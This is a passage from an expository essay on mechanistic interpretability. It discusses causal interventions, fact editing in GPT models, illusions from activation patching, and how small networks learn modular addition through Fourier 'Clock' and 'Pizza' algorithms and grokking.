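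Geiger and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiment by looking for the largest set of inputs within which every swap worked in both directions. They trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and it got 88% right. They swapped values among 1,000 of these problems, about a million ordered pairs, and found sizeable sets on which BERT matched parts of a logical algorithm. The sets were much smaller for an LSTM that got 46% right. With probes, the team could read the value of one variable at nearly every location they examined in BERT, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

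A swap can also succeed merely because it copies the finished answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that copying the entire last state before the output has the same effect as replacing the whole input. In the three-number task, this is easy to detect because the network then gives the source's answer. But addition modulo 7 has only two inputs, so swapping their total also gives the source's answer. Even a lookup table would pass this test at the point where it holds the finished answer. For that task, researchers also have to show how the network computes the total from the two numbers.

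### A trial case: editing facts in GPT-J

Budding's main evidence that language models can meet Davies's standard is a set of experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The pattern is narrow, covering only the prompts about one fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The proposed causal common factor is a middle-layer MLP that acts as a memory. The network's activations for the subject serve as a key, and the MLP returns a value that represents facts about the subject.

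To find the relevant layers, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, in which they ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually spoiled the answer. The third kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run. Across 1,000 statements, noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

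The team then edited the memory directly with a method called ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix so that the key for a subject retrieves a new value, such as one that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Their test set, CounterFact, contains 21,919 requests for such edits, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). They tested generalisation with paraphrases of the edited prompt, and specificity with prompts about similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris.

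*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the edits in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. It measured how much an edit raised the probability of the new answer to the edited prompt, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average was 99% in layer 6, where the edit is usually made. Budding describes generalisation as high and specificity as relatively high, with both below 100%, and takes this as preliminary evidence that the MLP works as a kind of causal common factor.

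The evidence for coverage is narrow because the CounterFact paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject. They don't test whether an edit about "the Eiffel Tower" also affects answers to prompts about "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars". In Cursor's interview *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, Budding suggests a harder test, which is to check whether a model edited to place Paris in Italy also places the Louvre there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite two other studies that found edits often fail to carry over to logically related facts.

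Meng and colleagues also built some of the generalisation into the edit. They averaged the key over 50 random texts placed before the subject, and chose a value that produced the new answer after such texts. Davies imagined a speaker who learns a new meaning from a few sentences and then applies it to others without help. A ROME edit that works in new contexts is weaker evidence of a shared cause than that speaker's success would be, because the researchers designed the edit to work in many contexts.

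More seriously, Hase and colleagues found that where causal tracing located a fact made almost no difference to whether an edit worked. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew, many of which causal tracing had placed outside the range of layers that researchers usually edit. They applied the same edit at eight other layers, from the first to the last, and the average score was above 96% at every one except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. In layer 6, edits were even slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there. These scores measure success on the edited prompt, not on its paraphrases.

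A successful edit therefore shows that a change in one layer can control the answer, but not that the layer held the original fact, since the information could be stored elsewhere and only pass through that layer. Budding accepts that causal tracing may not find the right component, and suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers with some redundancy. In that case the causal common factor would be a group of layers, and researchers would have to show that changing the group's stored value changes the answers. Budding's later thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, sets out criteria for "surgical interventions" based on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. Budding applies this framework to two methods and, for at least one of them, still finds the evidence for tacit knowledge convincing but preliminary.

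### Backup components

Ablating a component can make it look less important than it is, because other components may make up for the loss. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others, who found that when they removed a component from large language models, later components that are usually dormant became active.

Backups can also distort evidence about how general a mechanism is. Suppose a network adds all 49 pairs modulo 7 with one adder, but has a backup that handles totals below 7. Removing the adder makes the network fail only on the 21 pairs with totals of 7 or more, so the adder looks like a narrow mechanism for large totals. Researchers can guard against this by holding later components at their original activations during the ablation, so that they cannot respond to it. Meng and colleagues similarly froze MLP contributions at their values from the noisy run to see how much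 of a restored state's effect depended on them.

### Patches that open unused pathways

Patching can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a part of the network look important when the network does not normally use it. The risk is greatest when researchers patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units, and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. Researchers patch directions because networks often spread information over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a popular method, distributed alignment search, which trains the direction until patching along it produces the outputs that a proposed algorithm predicts.

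Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network that copies its input, x, to show the problem. Its three hidden units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is zero times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first has no effect because its weight is zero, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

Running the network on 1 (the base) gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 (the source) gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the source into the base gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Patching along the direction that weights the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, because it is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit. The output therefore matches the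 source, but through a pathway that no ordinary input uses.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to somebody. The right ending is "Mary". The model uses a signal about which name came first. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little to this behaviour, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. But patching one learned direction in the MLP reduced this preference by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when the team removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Patching a learned direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar removal.

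Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME-style edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This may explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the true carrier. Only 20% of its effect remained, so patching 5 into 1 gave 1.8. A correct explanation can therefore fail the test. They also regard the GPT-2 result as weak, because the patch changed the model's final choice in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already defended using a finer measure, arguing that several components often share a signal and no single one needs to change the answer.

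Wu and colleagues are right about the removal test, but the comparison with the whole MLP doesn't depend on it. Patching the whole MLP transfers every difference between the two runs at that point, and it did not shift the model towards the other name. Makelov and colleagues accept that two directions carrying the signal in an MLP could cancel each other out, but think it implausible that this happens in every layer where they expect the effect.

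Tanyel and Ayvaz turned the comparison with the whole state into a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions push the output the opposite way. Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such directions. In one example, a learned direction in a small Qwen model moved the judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Training the search to match the effect of the whole state removed most of the excess, both at the last state and inside the network. By this measure, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a somewhat inflated effect, since patching the whole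 stream reduced the preference by 123.6%.

The check can miss a misleading direction. In the tiny network, patching the whole hidden state raises the output by 4, and so does patching the misleading direction, so there is no excess to detect. A third direction, the first unit minus the second, lowers the output by 4 and cancels the misleading direction's effect. Researchers who test only the misleading direction could still mistake it for the one that normally carries the input.

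### Alignments that fit anything

Some representations may not lie along a direction, and researchers can look for these with more flexible alignment maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task can be a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different states in each layer, and that for every output, each layer has some state that produces it.

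The lookup table for addition modulo 7 shows why. Suppose its 49 input pairs produce 49 different patterns in some layer. A flexible enough map can assign the correct total to each pattern. When researchers swap one total for another, the map can translate the new total into a pattern that makes the network give the required answer. The algorithm then passes every swap even though the map is doing the addition.

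Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that depends on the order of the names. With flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With maps restricted to linear combinations of units, accuracy was nearly perfect only after training, and it rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

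However, the flexible maps had low accuracy when the team trained them on some names and tested them on others. Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, since it guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that it works on new inputs. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network represents the relevant variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this restriction for language models, reporting no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do represent causal variables this way, and Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that language models also encode some concepts non-linearly.

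For arithmetic, researchers can fit the map on some numbers and test it on others, then repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the map also succeeds on the untrained copy, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

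## Modular addition: a network taken apart completely

Researchers must think of an algorithm before they can test it by swapping values. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the weights of a small network that does addition modulo 113 and found its algorithm. They wrote down formulas for each stage from input to logits, then tested the formulas by substituting them for the network's activations.

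The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It read three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and produced 113 logits at the equals sign. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, for 40,000 epochs, or passes through this training set.

Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs, then rose abruptly to nearly 100% around epoch 10,000. This late jump is called grokking, and Power and colleagues had reported it a year earlier. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after going on holiday without stopping a training run.

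### Adding on a circle

The network represents numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The circle has 113 positions, so the number a sits a/113 of a full turn around it, and the cosine and sine of that angle are its coordinates. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 55 and 71, the total is 126 steps, which is one full turn and 13 more, so the answer is 13.

On a circle, larger totals don't need a separate subtraction step, because moving past the starting point has the same effect. Every pair therefore goes through the same steps.

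The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. On the circle with frequency k, each number lies k times as far round, so the angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113. For each frequency, the computation has three steps:

1. **Look up the coordinates.** The embedding, the fixed table of starting values for each token, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. **Combine the angles.** The attention heads and the MLP compute the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
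   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. **Compare the sum with every possible answer c.** A third identity gives cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each answer, so the output weights can store them.

The logit for c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the frequencies w that the network uses. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only when c is the correct remainder.

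The second step is hard for a network because it requires products, and most of a transformer's operations are weighted sums. Attention heads can supply products because each head multiplies the information it takes from a token by an attention weight that also depends on the input. In this network, the weight on the first number was approximately one half plus a wave that depended on a, minus the same wave for b. Two heads multiplied such weights by waves of the same frequency taken from the tokens. In the other two heads, the weights varied in opposite directions and the variations cancelled out, so together these heads passed on both numbers' coordinates at greater strength.

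### Five plus four, modulo 7

With seven positions and a frequency of 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 lies at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 lies at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities give the coordinates of the sum:

- cosine: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223
- sine: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

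These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, two steps round the circle, which is the position of 2. Comparing this position with each possible answer gives the scores in the first column of numbers below. The next two columns give the scores for frequencies 2 and 3. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would add nothing, because they give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1.

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
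|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but 1 and 3 follow at 0.62. Each frequency gives the next-highest scores to a different pair of wrong answers, so when all three are added, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

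With 113 numbers, a single frequency leaves a much smaller gap, because the best wrong answers score 0.998. At frequency 14, these are the answers 8 away from the right one. Nanda and colleagues point out that the same answers score −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores leaves them far below the right answer. Answers 16 away score above 0.96 at both frequencies, but well below zero at frequency 52. If the network's five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and those 16 away about 2.6.

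Several frequencies work better than one because the wrong answers that score closest to the right one differ between frequencies. Beckmann and Queloz explain the extra frequencies partly by the sharper peaks of faster waves, but a sharper peak does not help here. Since 113 is prime, every frequency gives the 113 possible answers the same set of scores in a different order, so the gap between the right answer and the next-highest score is always the same.

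### How well the formulas fit

Any list of 113 numbers can be broken down into waves of 56 frequencies, plus a constant. When Nanda and colleagues broke down the embedding this way, only six frequencies had substantial strength. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the team called the key frequencies.

The network's reliance on five frequencies is evidence about its method, because correct answers don't require it. In the example above, all three frequencies together produced the output of a lookup table, with one high score and six equal low ones. Similarly, a table for addition modulo 113 that gave one point to the right answer and none to the others would contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts.

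The weights from the neurons to the logits had the same structure. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced these weights with an error below 0.55% of their overall size. The team used these patterns to compute ten weighted sums of the neurons' activations. Under the algorithm, each sum should be proportional to the cosine or sine of w(a+b), and that single term explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation. Unlike a probe's readings, these sums come from the network's own output weights, so the logits depend on them.

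Most individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Each group of neurons affected the logits almost entirely through its own frequency. Five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variation in the logits across all pairs and possible answers.

### Removing and replacing parts

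The team measured how each change affected the loss, a penalty that is zero when the network gives the right answer a probability of 1. Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten sums that the algorithm uses | 0.00000012 |
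| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten sums | 5.27 |

Removing the ten sums made the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else at the same point in the network halved the loss. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements are tiny in absolute terms, since the network already gave almost all its probability to the correct answer for every pair, but they matter because the formulas contain nothing about particular pairs. If the network had still relied on stored answers, replacing its logits with five cosines should have made it worse.

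The account has some gaps. The team left the 79 less regular neurons untouched when it replaced the others. It also ignored a route by which information can bypass the MLP. Removing that route roughly tripled or quadrupled the loss but did not change accuracy. "Completely" therefore means that the formulas account for the network's answers, although the weights deviate slightly from the formulas.

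Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the others instead lowered the loss. The key frequencies differed between networks, so a component that matters in one network may have no counterpart at the same frequency in another.

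### From a table to a rule

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they looked for it earlier in training by tracking two quantities. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, and it falls as the algorithm develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

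- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network learned the training pairs. Excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so these answers did not depend on the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while accuracy on the training pairs stayed perfect and performance on the others stayed poor.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrank sharply, restricted loss kept falling and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

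The jump therefore came after most of the rule had formed. Before it, the team could improve the network's accuracy on unseen pairs by deleting everything except the key frequencies, which suggests that leftovers from memorisation were interfering with the right answers. The network answered training pairs correctly at both epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000, but it had switched from memorisation to the rule.

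The evidence for a rule is stronger than the evidence for a literal lookup table. Excluded loss measures how well the network performs without the key frequencies. The team assumed that memorised answers would be spread across many frequencies and so survive the removal of the key ones, but the team did not identify a separate stored entry for each training pair. Still, the result shows that the early answers came from something that failed on new pairs and that the network later no longer needed.

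Weight decay, the pressure towards small weights, appears to drive the change. A network has to store more as the number of training pairs grows, whereas the circular method costs the same however many there are. This explains several results from the team's other runs:

- Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, networks memorised the training pairs and never generalised. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, could take the place of weight decay.
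- With 60% or more of the pairs for training, networks generalised at once, with no delay. With 10% or 20%, they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.
- For addition modulo 53, where 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, networks generalised only after the team increased the weight decay fivefold. For addition modulo 401, where 30% is about 48,000 pairs, they generalised immediately.

Some structure may be present even before the circuit-formation phase. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on addition modulo 97 and examined them when they first got 99% of the training pairs right, at which point they got none of the unseen pairs right. Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and its phase, or starting angle, and used them to rebuild the network with perfectly regular waves. The rebuilt version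 got 85% of the unseen pairs right, while the same procedure applied to random weights did no better than chance. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, the networks never generalised and finished at 0.4% on unseen pairs, but their rebuilt versions reached 95.8%.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. But the rebuilding supplies part of that algorithm, because it gives every neuron a clean wave of equal strength. When the rebuilt networks kept the strengths and offsets learned by that early stage, they scored between 37% and 63%, compared with 67% to 86% under the simpler procedure. The early networks had many of the right frequencies and phases, but they were not yet using the rule, since they got every new pair wrong.

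Theoretical work has begun to explain where the frequencies come from. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks and found that frequencies compete within each neuron. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The winning frequency is the one that starts strongest and has the best match between the phases of the input and output weights, which explains why different starting weights lead to different key frequencies. The team divides grokking into memorisation and two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay removes noise and then refines the remaining waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises earlier analyses for often assuming that waves were relevant from the outset, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training pairs.

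### Other networks and operations

The circular method does not depend on attention. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a simple recurrent network on the same task, also using 30% of the pairs, and found six key frequencies in every part of it. Sums read from its final state matched the cosine and sine of w(a+b) with errors below 2%.

Removing any one frequency from the recurrent network's output left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. As Rangamani removed more of them, it fell:

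| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0.9% (chance) |

The frequencies therefore act as backups for one another, and removing them one at a time would have made all six look unimportant.

Earlier studies of networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 found all frequencies rather than a small set. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the small set appears when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents.

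The same trick works modulo 7, where the powers of 3 from exponent 0 to exponent 5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent for 4 is 4, and the exponent for 5 is 5. To multiply 5 by 4, we add their exponents to get 9, then subtract 6 because the powers repeat after six steps. That leaves 3, and the third power of 3 is 27, or 6 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

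Nguyen used the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, four key frequencies stood out and 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency. In the usual order, none did. About 80% of the networks trained from different starting weights used this method, and it appeared for ten different primes. This evidence is weaker than the replacement tests for addition because it consists of patterns in the embedding and the neurons. Nguyen also does not rule out other algorithms, and some networks trained on addition use a variant called Pizza. But the case shows that failing to find a general rule is weak evidence that a network lacks one.

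Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) also found the method in a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, they used the letters A to W for the numbers 0 to 22 and trained a small model to draw the letter for the sum of two others. With one fixed image per letter, the model showed grokking and used four frequencies. The trigonometric identities explained between 87% and 96% of the variation in the relevant activations.

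With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the model needed an extra layer before its attention heads, apparently to recognise the letters before adding. With that layer, it reached 94% on unseen pairs. The team also inserted a partly noisy image of a wrong letter during the drawing process. Early on, the model often replaced it with the right letter, but from the 20th of 50 steps onward it only cleaned up the wrong one. Here the circular structure faded as the drawing progressed, so whether researchers find the rule depends on which step they examine. Kim and colleagues leave open how far the result extends beyond modular addition.

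### Gaps in the training table

Most of these experiments drew their training pairs at random from the whole table. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) left out whole regions. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using a random 30% of the pairs outside the missing region. With no region missing, the model reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Pairs left out of training | Best accuracy on unseen pairs |
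|---|---|
| Both numbers 30 or lower | 99% |
| Both numbers 50 or lower | 77% |
| Both numbers 60 or lower | 57% |
| First number 50 or lower | 80% |
| First number 67 or lower | 8% |

A network that applied one exact rule to all numbers would have filled these gaps. Gu and colleagues argue that the distribution of the training pairs limits accuracy, because a network can only extend its answers to nearby pairs. However, leaving out a region also reduced the number of training pairs. In the last row, the network was trained on only about 9% of the addition table, and Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on so few pairs failed to generalise even when the pairs were scattered at random. Comparing scattered and patchy training sets of equal size would distinguish the two explanations.

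The fourth row also contains some evidence of generality. In training, the network had never seen a number from 0 to 50 in first place, but about 61% of the test pairs began with one. To score 80% overall, it must have got at least two thirds of those pairs right, using what it had learned about the same numbers in second place. Evans's speaker would similarly understand a familiar name in a new sentence. Separate entries for the training pairs could not explain even this partial success.

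### Why the case is favourable

The mechanism for modular addition is unusually easy to find, partly because there are only 12,769 possible inputs. Researchers can test a formula on all of them and know it has no hidden exceptions. Every question also has exactly one right answer, and mathematicians already knew that waves are a natural way to describe addition on a circle. That knowledge helps a lot, because nobody could see the regular pattern in multiplication until someone put the numbers in a suitable order.

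The clean result also depended heavily on how the network was trained. Strong weight decay removed the memorised answers that would otherwise have obscured the rule, and the network had no other task that might have used the same components. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay still generalised, but their embeddings were much less regular. Even with weight decay, the fit varied. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64% of the variation in the logits.

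Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this task. A language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text. Its components may serve many purposes at once, and nobody can test it on every input.

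## Whether the modular-addition network holds one rule or many votes

The computation that Nanda and colleagues recovered ends in a sum. Each of five frequency components, itself the combined output of dozens of neurons, contributes to the score of every possible answer. The bundle of 11 heuristics for addition modulo 7 also added up scores. Since the network that researchers understand best does the same, summing cannot be what separates a bundle of heuristics from a general rule.

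### Clock and Pizza

Networks can add on a circle in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can supply the products in the trigonometric identities. In the other, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so attention could only average the coordinates of the two numbers.

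They named the method that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock. At each frequency, its score for an answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)). The network with fixed attention used a method they named the Pizza:

1. **Look up the coordinates** of a and b on the circle, as in the Clock.
2. **Average the two points.** The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its coordinates are cos(w(a−b)/2) times the cosine and sine of w(a+b)/2. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre.
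3. **Double the angle.** The MLP can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. **Compare the result with every possible answer**, which gives the score |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are close together on the circle, the midpoint is near the edge and the signal is strong. If they are nearly opposite, the midpoint is near the centre and the signal almost vanishes. Modulo 7, the factor takes these values:

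| Difference between the inputs | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 or 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Each frequency is weak for two of the seven possible differences between the inputs, but another frequency is strong for those differences. For inputs 5 and 4, the three frequencies' combined score is 1.75 for the right answer and 0.22 for the highest-scoring wrong answers.

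The trained Pizza network relied on multiple circles to compensate for one another's errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network got every pair wrong at certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, while the Clock network reached 100%.

Neurons also partly compensate for the weakness within a single frequency. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits of a network with fixed attention, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. A faint second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, explains the difference. Its contribution is proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which adds most to the correct answer's logit when the Pizza factor is near zero.

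The two methods can probably occur together in one network. As Zhong and colleagues moved from fixed to ordinary attention in small steps, the trained networks changed from Pizza to Clock. They suggest that networks in between use Pizza on some circles and Clock on others.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this division. They trained 703 networks of each kind and studied all the neurons of a frequency as one group. In both kinds, the inputs to those neurons formed nearly the same disc of midpoints, as they did in the example Clock network that Zhong's team had published. They conclude that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding their embeddings, do keep the two angles separate.

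This probably overstates the similarity, because one of the original measures still separates the two architectures strongly on average, and some neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain the product terms. But the dispute is about the intermediate steps, and in every version each frequency's scores peak at or near the correct sum.

### How wrong votes add up to a right answer

Single neurons do not produce such a peak. When He and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on all the sums modulo 23, they found that each neuron had one frequency and one preferred position on the circle. A neuron centred on position m is most active when both inputs are near m, and it favours outputs near 2m.

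Seven such neurons, one for each number modulo 7, are enough to show how they combine. Suppose they all have frequency 1. The activation of the neuron centred on m is cos(w(a−m)) + cos(w(b−m)), or zero if that is negative. The neuron adds its activation times cos(w(c−2m)) to the score for c. For 5 and 4, the seven neurons respond as follows:

| Neuron centred on | Activation | Output it favours most |
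|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 5 |

The right answer is 2, but the only neuron that gives its highest score to 2 is inactive. The two strongest neurons give their highest scores to 1 and 3, and both also give 2 a fairly high score. The contributions from all the neurons sum to 1.30 for 2, 0.81 each for 1 and 3, and negative scores for the rest. These totals are exactly 1.30 times the scores of an ideal Clock at frequency 1. The seven neurons also have the Pizza weakness. For inputs 0 and 3, which are nearly opposite on the circle, the right answer still scores highest, but its score is only 0.32.

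He and colleagues explain the general case with neurons that square their input, which makes the algebra simpler. Apart from a scaling factor, such a neuron adds this to the score for c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(w(c−2m)) + cos(w(a+b+c−4m))

The first term is the same for every neuron of that frequency and peaks at the right answer. The other two depend on m and cancel when summed over neurons whose centres are evenly spread. The team calls this majority voting, although no active neuron in the example above gives its highest score to the right answer. The Pizza factor remains after the cancellation, so even with every frequency present, there are false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one.

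After training, the team also replaced the network's activation function. Accuracy stayed at 100% with absolute values or squares, but with cubes it fell to 3.6%, about what guessing would give. The answers therefore depend on how the neurons are arranged and on one broad property of the activation function, which is that part of its output stays the same when the input's sign is flipped.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that when neurons' phases are random and evenly distributed, the probability that the neurons give the right sum approaches 1 as their number grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread of phases for a generalised form of modular addition, and notes that the patterns in individual neurons don't explain how the neurons together reach the right answer.

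Yip and colleagues describe the same sum as numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. If a frequency had infinitely many neurons, one for every phase φ, their combined output would be an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running once round the circle.

Each neuron in a real network supplies one rectangle, so the number of rectangles is limited. In the network the team studied most closely, the rectangles for the four key frequencies missed the true area by 3% to 5%. The team also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. This limit is loose, at 48% to 70%, but it shows that the account captures some of how the MLP works beyond a list of its outputs. Of the 151 networks the team trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies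 for every neuron. In those 100 networks, 82% of the frequency groups had errors below 10%.

This fills a gap in the original analysis. Nanda and colleagues had formulas for the MLP's inputs and outputs but did not explain how the neurons turn the inputs into the outputs. That step matters because the evidence for a rule depends on how the network computes the total.

### Approximate cosets

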